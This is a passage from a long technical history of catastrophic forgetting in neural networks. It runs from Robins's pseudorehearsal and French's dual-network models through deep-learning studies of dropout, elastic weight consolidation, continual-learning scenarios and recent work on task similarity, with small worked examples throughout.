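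McClelland and colleagues also simulated the rat experiment. They trained a small network once per simulated day on 20 random associations, which represented the rat's other knowledge, along with one new association, which represented its memory of the shocks. The network's performance on the new association improved with more days of training and stayed within the error bars of the rats' results. This match is weak support for their theory because they had adjusted the learning rate to fit the data. They also treated the hippocampus as a "black box", with the program supplying its replays. The program supplied the 20 old associations intact every day too, although the theory did not specify what would do this in a brain.

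### Rehearsal without the old items

McClelland and colleagues had suggested some possible sources of old material, including fresh encounters with the world, reminiscence, and spontaneous reactivation during sleep. In *Pseudo-recurrent connectionist networks*, French (1997) thought that fresh encounters could explain only part of human memory. They might maintain a person's knowledge of cars or children, but French could still clearly picture his grandfather's kitchen table, though he had not seen it for twenty years and had seen thousands of other tables since.

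French also tested whether slow learning would prevent forgetting without rehearsal of any old material. A network with eight input, four hidden and eight output units learned to reproduce twelve simple patterns, and then learned two new pairs whose outputs were the reverse of their inputs. French tried learning rates from 0.01 down to 0.0001. Over 50 runs, the network never reproduced more than one of the original twelve patterns correctly after learning the new pairs. Relearning the twelve took as long as learning them the first time, so there were no savings by Hetherington and Seidenberg's measure.

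French had chosen the new pairs to do as much harm as possible, so the experiment doesn't show how much a network usually forgets when it learns slowly. He was also a little unfair to present it as a criticism of McClelland and colleagues, who had called for learning that was both gradual and interleaved. But he was right that interleaving is the essential part, and that they had no mechanism to provide it.

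Anthony Robins had proposed one in 1995, which he called pseudorehearsal. It needs the trained network but none of the items that trained it:

1. Feed the trained network a random input and record the output. The two together form a pseudopattern.
2. Repeat this with other random inputs to build up a set of pseudopatterns.
3. Train the network on the new items and the pseudopatterns mixed together, using the recorded outputs as targets, until it gets the new items right.
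4. Before the next set of new items arrives, discard the pseudopatterns and make fresh ones, which will reflect everything the network has learned so far.

This can work because the weights define a function that gives an output for every possible input, including inputs the network has never received. The old items are a few points on this function. Pseudopatterns sample it at other points, and training that preserves the outputs at enough of these points tends to preserve the outputs for the old items too.

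The three-weight network shows how much depends on the sample. It starts with the weights (0.5, 0.5, 0), which are right for item 1, and has to learn item 2. Suppose it also trains on a single pseudopattern, recorded beforehand, until both are right:

| Rehearsed along with item 2 | Output for item 1 afterwards (target 1) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.75 |
| Item 1 itself, (1, 1, 0) → 1 | 1 |
| Pseudopattern (0, 1, 0) → 0.5 | 1 |
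| Pseudopattern (1, 0, 1) → 0.5 | 0.83 |
| Pseudopattern (0, 0, 1) → 0 | 0.5 |

One pseudopattern protects item 1 as well as true rehearsal does, and another prevents a third of the loss. The last increases the loss, because it holds the third weight at zero and leaves the whole correction to the second weight, on which item 1 depends. Adding more pseudopatterns does not solve the problem in a network this small, because three independent ones would fix all three weights at their old values and the unit could never learn item 2. Larger networks can satisfy more pseudopatterns, but French warned that they too may fail to learn if there are too many.

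Robins found that pseudorehearsal reduced interference significantly on several tasks compared with training on the new items alone, but did not work as well as rehearsing the original items. We would expect both results. True rehearsal practises exactly the items on which the network will be tested, whereas pseudorehearsal also preserves the network's answers to inputs it was never taught, and these answers can conflict with the new material.

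Rehearsing approximations of what was learned earlier removes the need for the perfect record that Murre's random reminders required. Robins argued in 1996 that it was also the more plausible biological mechanism, because no animal has a complete and accurate record of everything it has learned. He suggested that something similar might happen in sleep.

### Two networks that train each other

Robins's method still needs somewhere to keep the pseudopatterns while the network that produced them is changing. French solved this by splitting the network in two. An early-processing area learns new items, and a final-storage area holds what the system has already learned. When a new item arrives, the final-storage area receives random inputs, and its outputs become training targets for the early-processing area. The early-processing area trains on these pseudopatterns together with the new item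 until it has learned them all. The program then copies the early-processing area's weights into the final-storage area.

French tested it on the task he later used with Chater, learning the parties of 20 members of Congress, ten from each party, one at a time. He then counted how many members it still got right, counting an output as right if it was within 0.2 of the target. Standard backpropagation scored about 40 per cent. With five pseudopatterns for each new member, the score rose to 65 per cent, and with 50 it reached 85 per cent.

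Pseudopatterns also produced the gradual forgetting that McCloskey and Cohen had found missing. With standard backpropagation, the error rose sharply between the last member learned and the one before it, and on average only the last member met the criterion. With 25 pseudopatterns, the last eight members met the criterion on average, the six before them came close, and the error grew slowly further back in the list.

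The forgetting was gradual, but the material was rather helpful. Members of a party tend to vote alike, so the system could get an early member right by knowing how Republicans vote, without retaining anything about that person. French didn't test it on members it had never seen. In a harder test, the system learned whether 20 mushrooms were edible or poisonous, then learned 20 near-doubles, each differing from its partner in at most three of 22 attributes but with the opposite answer. For this test French replaced the copying of weights, which he conceded was psychologically implausible, with pseudopatterns sent in both directions. The system still recognised 78 per cent of the original mushrooms, compared with 49 per cent for standard backpropagation, and relearned the full set in 43 epochs instead of 88.

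In a third data set, measurements of cats and dogs, French also found that the system represented cats with fewer active hidden units as he increased the number of pseudopatterns. His sharpening procedure had forced networks to do this to reduce hidden-layer overlap, but here it happened without any special rule.

Bernard Ans and Stéphane Rousset, in Grenoble, had independently arrived at a similar design, which they described in *Avoiding catastrophic forgetting by coupling two reverberating neural networks* (1997). It differed from French's mainly in how it made the pseudopatterns. A random input usually resembles nothing the network has learned, so the output it produces may be mostly noise. In Ans and Rousset's networks, the hidden layer also connects back to the input layer and learns to reproduce the input. To clean up a random input, the network passes it to the hidden layer, uses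 the reproduction as the next input, and repeats. After several rounds, the activity has usually settled closer to patterns that reflect what the network has learned, and the network then sends it to the other network as a pseudopattern.

Three years later Ans and Rousset, in *Neural networks with a self-refreshing memory*, tried the system on arithmetic. It learned 916 additions in ordinary decimal notation and then 229 in octal (base 8), where 7 + 46 = 53 is written 07 + 56 = 65. The network received one pseudopattern for every octal sum. Its score on the decimal sums dipped at first, then returned to 100 per cent while it was still learning the octal ones. The same happened, after a longer dip, when the first task was an unrelated operation on the digits. Without pseudopatterns the network forgot much of the first task, and forgot most when the two tasks were unrelated. When the pseudopatterns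 came from a single pass, without the extra rounds, it could not learn the octal sums.

These tasks follow rules, but the transfer between networks also worked for arbitrary pairs. Ans and Rousset trained one network on 20 arbitrary pairs of random patterns, then passed on only the pseudopatterns that were very different from all 20, discarding 87 per cent of those it produced. The other network still learned all 20 pairs perfectly. A network can therefore pass on a memory through examples that are very different from the ones it learned. However, the experiment only copied a memory into an empty network and did not test whether the memory could be protected from a second list.

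Ans and Rousset's system, like McLaren's network, remembered more than people do. French's system came closer to human forgetting, but he did not test it on Barnes and Underwood's word lists.

### The settlement of 1999

French's 1999 review is a useful record of the debate at that point, though he had invented one of the remedies he favoured. He agreed with McCloskey and Cohen, and with Ratcliff, that catastrophic interference was a serious problem for networks that keep all their knowledge in a single set of shared weights. But he did not apply this conclusion to every distributed memory, since some models that did not use standard backpropagation forgot gradually. His position was therefore compatible with Hetherington and Seidenberg's objection that a few simulations could not establish a limit of the whole connectionist approach.

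The review also accepted savings as a second measure of forgetting, to be reported alongside the accuracy of the network's answers. This was a limited concession to Hetherington and Seidenberg. French had argued two years earlier that quick relearning isn't enough for an animal to survive in a harsh environment, because the animal has to remember things without being shown them again.

French thought the likely remedy was some form of rehearsal, a separate store for new learning, or both. This partly supported each side. Hetherington and Seidenberg's overlapping schedule was a form of rehearsal, and French agreed that rehearsal works. But he objected that it is not truly sequential learning, which was McCloskey and Cohen's point about concurrent training. In calling for a second store, he also conceded to them that a standard network by itself was an inadequate model of memory.

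Pseudopatterns partly met French's objection. In the two-network models, the environment never repeats an item after presenting it, so the learning appears sequential, but the system still interleaves new items with reminders that it generates itself instead of getting them from a teacher. French was willing to call this true sequential learning, but he was less sure that brains do it. He left open whether brains need two networks to avoid catastrophic forgetting, and whether they produce anything like pseudopatterns, perhaps during dreaming sleep.

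## The problem restated for deep learning, 2013 to 2019

The subject drew little attention in the years after French's review. Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues (2013) wrote in *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks* that it had been neglected since 2006, when neural networks began to revive under the name of deep learning. They gave no reason, but one may be the way researchers trained the new networks. They would collect one large set of examples, shuffle it, and go through it many times. This is concurrent training, under which McCloskey and Cohen's networks had learned everything. When new examples arrived, an engineer could add them to the old ones and train again from the beginning. According to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, companies still tend to do this, despite the computing cost.

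### Units that compete

Catastrophic interference came up again in 2013 in *Compete to Compute*, a paper by Srivastava, Masci and colleagues that was mainly about something else. They proposed a hidden layer whose units compete in pairs, a design they called local winner-take-all. For each input, only the more active unit of a pair passes its activation on, and backpropagation sends the error back only through that unit. Different inputs have different winners, so learning about one kind of input should leave unchanged many of the weights that another kind depends on. French had reasoned in much the same way when he proposed sharpening.

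They tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. They trained each network on the digits 0 to 4, then on 5 to 9, and then tested it on 0 to 4 again. They compared the competing units with the S-shaped units of the 1980s and with rectified linear units, which output 0 for a negative input and pass a positive one on unchanged. All the networks had three hidden layers of 1,000 units, and the figures are averages over ten runs.

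| Hidden units | Error on 0–4 at first | Error on 0–4 after learning 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Competing pairs | 1.55% | 6.12% |
| Rectified linear | 1.30% | 16.63% |
| S-shaped | 1.38% | 57.84% |

Guessing among five digits would give an error of 80 per cent, so the traditional S-shaped units lost most of what they had learned. The exact figures depended on the learning rate, but retention was usually about twice as good with the competing units as with the rectified ones, and always much worse with the S-shaped units.

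The test was easier than McCloskey and Cohen's, however. Each network had five output units. Before training on the digits 5 to 9, Srivastava and colleagues saved the weights leading into those units and replaced them with random ones, then restored the saved weights before the final test. The experiment therefore measured only how much the hidden layers had changed, and no network had to decide whether an image showed a 3 or an 8.

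### Two training methods, four kinds of unit, three pairs of tasks

Goodfellow and colleagues credited this work with making the subject popular again but thought its evidence was limited because it came from one group of settings, one training method and one pair of tasks. They tested every combination of two training methods and four activation functions, the rules that turn a hidden unit's summed input into its output.

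The two training methods were ordinary gradient descent and dropout, which was then new. Dropout switches off a random selection of units for each training example, typically half of the hidden units and a fifth of the inputs, so that no unit can depend on any particular other unit being active. At test time all the units are on, with their outgoing weights scaled down to compensate. The activation functions were the S-shaped curve, the rectified linear unit, local winner-take-all, and maxout, which divides the units into groups and passes on only the largest value in each group.

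For each of the eight combinations, they trained 25 networks on each of three pairs of tasks, or 600 networks in all. Every network had two hidden layers, but they chose the layer sizes, starting weights and learning-rate schedules at random, because a researcher who tunes networks by hand may be better at tuning a favourite method, or may want it to win.

In the first pair, both tasks were to recognise MNIST digits with their pixels permuted. Each task used a different permutation, which rearranged the pixels of every image in the same way. Goodfellow and colleagues compared this to learning Italian after Spanish. A Spanish speaker already understands second-person verbs and only needs to learn the new words, and a network might likewise keep its detectors for pen strokes and learn which pixels now make up a stroke. The networks managed both tasks, but probably not in this way. In the best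 network, the first layer of weights looked much the same before and after the second task, so the higher layers had apparently adapted to the permuted input instead.

In the second pair, both tasks were to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative, first for one product category and then for another. The third pair combined review classification with digit classification, using only two of the ten digits so that both tasks had two possible answers.

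After every pass through the new task, they measured each network's error on both the old task and the new one, so each network produced a series of points. They plotted the points from all 25 networks together and drew the lower-left edge, which shows the lowest new-task error available at each level of old-task error. Suppose there were three points, with old and new errors of 2 and 10 per cent, 4 and 3 per cent, and 5 and 6 per cent. The first two would lie on the edge, because each is better than the other on one task. The third would not, because the second has lower error on both. The curve lets a reader compare two methods without first deciding how much the old task matters.

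Dropout gave the better combined result on the two tasks for every activation function and all three task pairs. It also had the best curves, both at the ends and in between. Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that this was partly because dropout allowed larger networks. Without dropout, researchers kept networks small so that they would generalise, which left little room for a second task. Among rectified linear networks for ordinary MNIST, the best one they found with dropout had 56 per cent more weights than the best one without it. But size cannot be the whole explanation, because dropout also helped on the pair of reviews and digits, where the best networks with dropout were mostly smaller than those without it.

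The curves plot error rather than the rise in error, so networks trained with dropout may do better without forgetting less. Dropout was already known to improve performance on single tasks, and a network that starts with a lower error on the old task can forget just as much as another and still end with a lower error.

The ranking of the activation functions changed with the conditions, and S-shaped units were the worst under some and the best under others. Local winner-take-all with ordinary gradient descent was the worst of the eight methods when the tasks were two kinds of review, but local winner-take-all reached the lowest new-task error when they were reviews and digits. Only maxout with dropout appeared on part of the best overall curve for every pair of tasks. Goodfellow and colleagues did not repeat the split of 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, so they did not directly contradict the result from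 it, but they rejected the idea that competing units resist forgetting in general.

### Old data behind the scenes

Their procedure was only partly sequential. During the second task, no weight changed in response to an old example. But training stopped only when the error on held-out examples from both tasks together had not improved for 100 epochs, so old examples helped determine when to stop. For the curves, they then chose the best points from 25 networks according to test errors on both tasks. The curves therefore show which compromises a method can reach, but someone who had discarded the old data would not know which network to choose or when to stop training it.

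In the same paper, Goodfellow and colleagues point out that some learners other than neural networks forget a first task completely after training on a second. These learners, such as the support vector machine (a standard classification method), have a convex objective, an error surface shaped like a single bowl, and always end training in the same place wherever they start. If they still get an old example right, it is because the two tasks happen to be similar.

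This holds only if the bowl has a single lowest point. The three-weight unit from the start of this history also has a convex error, but when it trains on item 2 alone, every set of weights in which the last two sum to 0 is equally good. It stops at the set nearest its starting weights, (0.5, 0.25, −0.25), and its output for item 1 is still 0.75. If training also penalises large weights, even slightly, as it does in a support vector machine, the only lowest point is (0, 0, 0), and the output for item 1 falls to 0. A network trained by gradient descent keeps some of what it learned on its first task because its final weights depend on its starting weights.

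### A different question

Most researchers in the 1980s and 1990s wanted a network that forgot as people do. By that standard even McLaren's network fell short, because it forgot too little. Goodfellow and colleagues had no human forgetting curve and did not need one, because for them remembering more was always better, as long as the network could still learn the new task. They drew on the theory of complementary learning systems, in which the hippocampus replays memories, and concluded that a learning algorithm may forget if something else makes up for it.

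The deep learning studies also changed what networks had to remember. McCloskey and Cohen tested networks on the same sums and word pairs they had taught them, whereas the deep learning studies used new images of the same digits. A network could forget every individual image it had trained on and still score perfectly, so these studies measure retention of a skill and provide little evidence about memory for particular items.

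The old argument over whether strict blocking is realistic became an argument about engineering. Researchers could justify blocking on the grounds that a robot might lack the memory to store old data, or that a hospital might not be allowed to keep it, without having to show that a child or a volunteer learns in blocks. But these restrictions then have to apply to the whole procedure, including the choice of settings, and much of the criticism after 2016 was about studies that had relaxed them.

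### Elastic weight consolidation

The best-known method of the period came from DeepMind. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, started from the fact that a large network can usually perform a task equally well with many different sets of weights. Some set that suits the new task probably lies close to the set that suits the old one. Their method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), looks for it by adding a penalty to the error on the new task:

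L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ (λ/2) F_i (θ_i − θ_i*)²

Here θ stands for all the weights, and L_B(θ) is the error on the new task, B. For each weight i, θ_i is its current value and θ_i* is its value at the end of the old task, A. The penalty pulls each weight back toward θ_i* like a spring with stiffness F_i, and λ sets how much the old task matters compared with the new one.

The stiffness is an estimate of how much task A depends on the weight. It comes from the Fisher information, F, which measures how strongly the network's output probabilities respond to a small change in that weight. Near a minimum of the error on task A, F also measures how steeply that error curves upwards as the weight changes. The method calculates F once, at the end of task A, and then no longer needs the task's examples.

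The three-weight unit shows what the stiffness adds. For a linear unit with squared error, F_i is the square of the input on connection i, averaged over the old items. Item 1, with the input (1, 1, 0), therefore gives the three weights importances of 1, 1 and 0. Starting from (0.5, 0.5, 0) and training on item 2 with λ = 1, the unit ends up as follows:

| Penalty | Final weights | Output for item 1 (target 1) | Output for item 2 (target 0) |
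|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.5, 0.25, −0.25) | 0.75 | 0 |
| The same for every weight | (0.5, 0.33, −0.17) | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| EWC | (0.5, 0.5, −0.5) | 1 | 0 |

An equal penalty on every weight protects item 1 a little and stops the unit from fully learning item 2. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) puts no penalty on the third weight, because item 1 never used it, so the unit can make the whole correction for item 2 by changing that weight alone.

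The method does less well when the new item depends on a weight that the old one also uses. Suppose the second item is (0, 1, 0) with target 0. The weights (1, 0, 0) would suit both items, since a rise in the first weight can make up for a fall in the second. But EWC pulls each weight back toward its old value separately, so it ignores such trade-offs. With λ = 1 it stops at (0.5, 0.25, 0), which gives 0.75 for item 1 and 0.25 for the new item, so both are wrong. With a full table of how each pair of weights interacts, EWC would find the right answer, but for a network with a million weights that table would have a trillion entries.

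French and Chater had used a similar penalty in 2002, estimating the shape of the error surface from random inputs. Kirkpatrick and colleagues acknowledged this but described the earlier method as slow and limited to small models. The computation EWC requires grows only in proportion to the number of weights and training examples.

### Digits and Atari games

In their first test, a network learned MNIST digits under a series of pixel permutations, one after another. With plain gradient descent, performance on the first permutation fell as soon as training on the second began, and fell further with each new one. An equal penalty on every weight preserved more of the network's performance on the first permutation but prevented it from learning the second properly, as in the small example. With EWC, the network learned long sequences of permutations with only a modest increase in error, which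 was smaller than the increase with dropout alone.

They also looked at which weights each task depended on. When two permutations differed greatly, the tasks relied on different weights in the early layers but shared weights near the output, where the answers were the same ten digits.

The second test was much harder. A single network had to learn ten Atari video games, chosen from 19 that such networks could play at human level when trained on only one game. Each game added at most 1 point to the total, with 1 meaning human-level play, so the maximum was 10. With plain gradient descent the total stayed below 1, because the network never managed more than one game at a time. With EWC it learned several games but scored lower than ten separate networks.

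EWC was only one part of the system, which also had a module that recognised which game was on, a few adjustable values in each layer reserved for each game, and a store of recent play from each game for short-term rehearsal. The schedule was not strictly blocked either, since games came back several times. The scores with and without EWC began to differ only when the network returned to games that EWC had been protecting. The plain network gained little from returning to the same games, so the penalty evidently mattered. But the experiment is closer to Hetherington and Seidenberg's schedule of recurring problems than to McCloskey and Cohen's two blocks.

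Kirkpatrick and colleagues concluded that their own method was too confident that some weights were unimportant. They had trained a network on one game and added random noise to its weights. The network tolerated the noise better when it was concentrated on weights that the Fisher information rated as unimportant. But noise confined to weights that should not have mattered at all did just as much harm as noise spread according to the ratings.

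### Harder tests

In *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (2017), Kemker, McClure and colleagues doubted that anyone had overcome the problem. They compared EWC with four other approaches on MNIST, photographs of 200 bird species, and 100 kinds of sound. PathNet freezes a path through the network after each task. GeppNet stores all its training data and replays it, and a variant adds a short-term memory that it replays during a "sleep" phase. The fixed expansion layer keeps most of its units inactive to reduce overlap.

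The networks were trained on three kinds of sequence. In the first, each session used a new permutation of the inputs. In the second, the networks learned half of the classes together and then the rest one at a time. In the third, they learned the birds and then the sounds, or the other way round. Each score below is the average performance on everything learned so far, averaged again over the data sets. A score of 1 would match a plain network trained on all the data at once.

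| Method | Permuted inputs | One new class at a time | Birds and sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| EWC | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| PathNet | 0.71 | – | 0.67 |
| GeppNet | 0.28 | 0.82 | 0.28 |
| GeppNet with short-term memory | 0.23 | 0.79 | 0.22 |
| Fixed expansion layer | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) was clearly the best method for keeping two very different tasks in one network. When new classes were added one at a time, it did no better than a network with no protection against forgetting. On the digits, it learned each new class perfectly but almost entirely forgot the original ones, while on the birds it kept a little of the old material and learned none of the new species.

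More surprisingly, EWC had no average advantage on permuted inputs, the kind of test that had established its reputation. It beat the plain network on digits and birds but did much worse on sounds. Kemker and colleagues also set stricter rules, allowing held-out examples from the current session only. They point out that Kirkpatrick and colleagues, who invented EWC, had kept held-out examples from all earlier tasks and used them to limit forgetting. Kirkpatrick and colleagues did use such examples in their longer digit experiment to decide when to stop training, explaining that they wanted to give dropout its best chance.

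GeppNet did well with new classes because it could rehearse everything it had seen. But it took nearly 19 hours to learn the bird classes one at a time, compared with 13 minutes for EWC. On permuted inputs, it kept much of the first session but learned little of the later ones. No method did well on all three kinds of sequence, and Kemker and colleagues concluded that the problem was unsolved.

### Choosing a network without hindsight

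Pfülb and Gepperth (2019), in *A comprehensive, application-oriented study of catastrophic forgetting in DNNs*, went further by restricting which data the experimenter could use at each step. The experimenter had to choose the network's size and first learning rate using only the first task, and could not use old data to decide when to stop training or future data for any purpose. They objected that Goodfellow et al., Srivastava et al. and Kirkpatrick et al. had all chosen their networks after seeing the results on every task.

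They used nine collections of images, took ten classes from each, and divided the learning into two stages. The second stage introduced five new classes, or one new class, or a new permutation of the pixels. For comparison, they also reported the best accuracy at any point in the second stage, which an experimenter could find only by keeping old data. These are the results for MNIST, taking the worst case where they had tried several divisions of the digits:

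| Second stage | Plain network: best point | Plain network: end | EWC: best point | EWC: end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New permutation | 99% | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| One new digit | 88% | 10% | 99% | 71% |
| Five new digits | 49% | 48% | 50% | 31% |

A network that labels every image as the newest digit scores 10 per cent. With one new digit, EWC prevented much of the drop to that level, but someone with no old data to show when to stop training would have ended up with 71 per cent instead of 99. With five new digits, EWC did not help. Dropout and local winner-take-all also failed on the five-digit splits, although these included Srivastava and colleagues' own division into 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. This time the networks had to choose among all ten digits, and nobody restored the old output weights.

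Another method, which trains a network on each stage and then merges the networks' weights, reached 84 per cent accuracy on the five-digit splits. But Pfülb and Gepperth could find the right balance between the two networks only by testing on old data, which their own rules prohibited.

On permuted pixels, no network, not even a plain one, forgot on any of the nine collections. This makes permuted digits a poor test of a remedy, at least with only two tasks. The scrambling probably makes the inputs of the two tasks so different that they interfere little, while the answers stay the same. Later experiments showed that the effects of similarity between tasks are more complicated than this.

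### Whether the network knows which task it faces

By 2018 the published results for EWC seemed to contradict one another, with good scores in some studies and total failure in others on the same digits. van de Ven and Tolias (2019), in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, traced much of the disagreement to what the network has to answer at test time. They divided MNIST into five tasks of two digits each, 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on, and distinguished three settings. Suppose that the network sees a 4:

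- In task-incremental learning, it knows that the image comes from the third pair and only has to say whether it is a 4 or a 5.
- In domain-incremental learning, it does not know the pair, but only has to say whether the image is the first or second digit of its pair, which here means even or odd.
- In class-incremental learning, it has to say which of the ten digits it is.

They trained the same basic network in all three settings and averaged the results over 20 runs:

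| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 87.2% | 59.2% | 19.9% |
| EWC | 98.6% | 64.0% | 20.0% |
| Generative replay | 99.5% | 95.7% | 90.8% |
| All data so far | 99.7% | 98.4% | 97.9% |

The same method on the same images looks like a near-complete success in the first column and a complete failure in the third. A score of 20 per cent there is what a network would get by remembering only the last two digits. In generative replay, which descends from Robins's pseudorehearsal, a second network learns to produce images like those of earlier tasks, and an older copy of the main network labels them.

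Knowing the task helps mainly because the network can then have separate output units for each task. Training on 8 and 9 leaves the weights into the units for 0 and 1 unchanged, much as Srivastava and colleagues had protected their output weights by saving them. McCloskey and Cohen's context units had given their network the same kind of information, but the network had no separate output units for each list. In task-incremental learning, an engineer could even avoid forgetting entirely by training a separate network for each task, so success in this setting means little unless the tasks share something useful.

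Protecting old weights is not enough for class-incremental learning, because the network never sees a 1 and a 7 during the same task and so never learns to distinguish them. Even if it kept its old weights perfectly, it could tell 0 from 1 and 6 from 7, but not 1 from 7. Ratcliff's recognition networks had shown a similar gap between retaining items and telling them apart from others. Replay fills the gap by training the network on old and new digits together, which makes the training concurrent again.

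EWC again did better on the permuted digits. Over ten permutations in the domain-incremental setting, it averaged 94.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 78.5 per cent for the unprotected network. The advantage that Kirkpatrick and colleagues reported therefore held for long sequences of permuted-digit tasks, but not for learning new digits.

van de Ven and Tolias got their good task-incremental result only by making λ several orders of magnitude larger than usual. Telling two digits apart is so easy that the network ends each task with almost no error, which makes the gradients, and therefore F, very small. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, identify this as a general fault. In the common version of EWC, the importance of a weight depends on the square of the gap between the network's probability for the right answer and 1. As the probability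 rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the squared gap falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, so the better a network knows an example, the less protection that example gets.

Researchers still use EWC widely, often as a baseline for newer methods, including methods for large language models. Liu and Chang describe its performance as consistently suboptimal and note that methods that store old examples usually do better. Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, gained 2 percentage points on an image recognition test by removing the bias against well-learned examples.

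## What makes a network forget more or less: findings since 2020

Most deep learning studies of forgetting in the 2010s compared remedies. From about 2020, more researchers kept the training procedure unchanged and varied one condition at a time to find out when and how much an ordinary network forgets. They mostly chose conditions that the two sides had argued about in 1989, such as the similarity of old and new material, the size of the network, and the order of training.

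### Which layers change

Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained three standard types of image network on five classes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and then on the other five. Each task had its own output layer, so any forgetting had to come from the layers the tasks shared. During the second task, the layers nearest the input hardly changed, while those nearest the output changed a great deal. Resetting the layers nearest the output to their values from before the second task restored much of the lost accuracy, and resetting those nearest the input helped far less.

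Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and replay both reduced forgetting by keeping the layers near the output stable. But a network can also avoid forgetting when these layers change. In an artificial example where the two tasks activated orthogonal features, the weights near the output changed a lot, but the old answers did not change at all.

### Similar tasks and different ones

Ramasesh and colleagues found that similarity between tasks could reduce or increase forgetting. When a network learned to tell two animals apart, it forgot less if it next learned another pair of animals than if it learned a pair of objects. But when a network first learned four classes (deer, dog, ship and truck) and then learned cat and horse, it forgot the deer and dog more than the ship and truck.

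They explained this by how the network represents the images, which need not match how people would group them. A network trained only on animals has not learned to represent objects differently than animals, so a new pair of objects activates much the same features as the animals do. A network trained on both kinds has learned to separate them, so training it on cats and horses mostly leaves the features for ships unchanged. They supported this with a simplified model in which the hidden features stay fixed and only the output weights change. In this model, how much training on a new item disrupts the output for an old one depends on the error on the new item and the overlap between the two items' features, as in the three-weight example.

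This rule also shows why intermediate similarity can cause the most forgetting. Suppose a linear unit learns item 1 and then item 2, each with an input of length 1, and that a single set of weights, also of length 1, would fit both. The overlap is the cosine of the angle between the two inputs. If the unit starts from zero, its error on item 2 after learning item 1 is at most the sine of that angle, because in learning item 1 it has already learned part of any similar item.

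| Angle between inputs | Overlap | Largest error on item 2 | Largest damage to item 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (identical) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 15° | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| 75° | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| 90° (orthogonal) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Forgetting peaks when new items are moderately similar to old ones. Identical items do no damage because they leave no error to correct, and orthogonal items do none because the correction doesn't carry over to the old items. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, proved the corresponding result for whole tasks. Ramasesh and colleagues found the same peak in a real network when the second task used images that blended those of the first task with those of a different one.

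### Reusing a trained unit

The linear example leaves out the hidden layer, where learning a new task can either change units already in use or recruit idle ones. Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021), in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, studied this with a method from statistical physics. A fixed "teacher" network supplies the right answers, and a "student" network learns to reproduce them. Each teacher represents one task, and the researcher can set the similarity between two tasks exactly by choosing the teachers' weights. In the simplest case, each teacher had one hidden unit and the student had two, enough to learn both tasks. The student still forgot the first task, and forgot most when the teachers were moderately similar.

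Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues (2022), in *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting*, proposed a mechanism for why partly similar tasks interfere with each other. The first task trains one of the student's hidden units and leaves the other almost idle. If the second teacher is unrelated to the first, gradient descent mostly recruits the idle unit. If the teachers are identical, the trained unit needs no change. If they are partly similar, gradient descent adjusts the trained unit to fit the new task and uses the idle unit to make up the difference. Adjusting the trained unit damages performance on the first task. This is a precise case of Sutton's 1986 warning that gradient descent changes useful units most and neglects spare ones. The paper's title refers to Abraham Maslow's remark that a person whose only tool is a hammer is tempted to treat everything as a nail.

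Lee, Goldt and Saxe distinguished similarity in the features that tasks need from similarity in the readout, the way the output combines those features. Classifying digits as odd or even and then as small or large can use the same features with different readouts, while counting blue squares and then red circles needs different features but can use the same readout. In larger student networks, forgetting was initially fastest when the readouts were similar. For a given total similarity, forgetting was worst when the features and readouts were about equally similar.

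Later studies disagree on how general the peak is. *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (Jarvis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that it appears only if individual hidden units specialise, which depends heavily on the starting weights. In networks without specialised units, forgetting grew as the tasks became less alike. *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (2026) reports the reverse, with a strong peak in what it calls the unspecialised regime and forgetting that falls steadily as tasks become more alike in the specialised one. The two studies may be using "specialised" differently, but the conflict is unresolved.

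Other recent experiments found no peak in forgetting at moderate similarity. In *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026), forgetting rose steadily as the tasks shared fewer classes. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found no statistically significant effect of similarity in networks that learn by trial and error, and in some of its comparisons the most similar tasks caused the most forgetting. There are good reasons why moderate similarity can be worst, but this is not a general law, and knowing only that two tasks are similar is little help in predicting how much a network will forget.

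### Bell and Lawrence's behavioural experiments

In *Behavioral experiments for understanding catastrophic forgetting*, Bell and Lawrence (2021) tested small networks the way a psychologist tests experimental subjects. Most of the networks had one hidden layer of 256 units. They sorted striped patterns into two categories by the spacing of the stripes, regardless of orientation.

In one sequence of three tasks, the spacing that divided the categories changed from task to task, which Bell and Lawrence called a semantic shift. After the second task, the error on the first had risen from 0.087 to 1.412. In another sequence, the dividing spacing stayed the same and only the typical orientation changed, a perceptual shift. The error on the first task then rose only from 0.076 to 0.079.

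They then generated 30 random pairs of tasks and counted a network as forgetting if its error on the first task rose by more than 0.2. It forgot in 17 of the pairs. With random pairs of handwritten digits, the figure was 18 out of 30, and a much larger network trained on photographs forgot in 19 out of 30, though by a looser threshold. Sequential training on two blocks is therefore not enough to cause substantial forgetting, and much depends on what the blocks contain.

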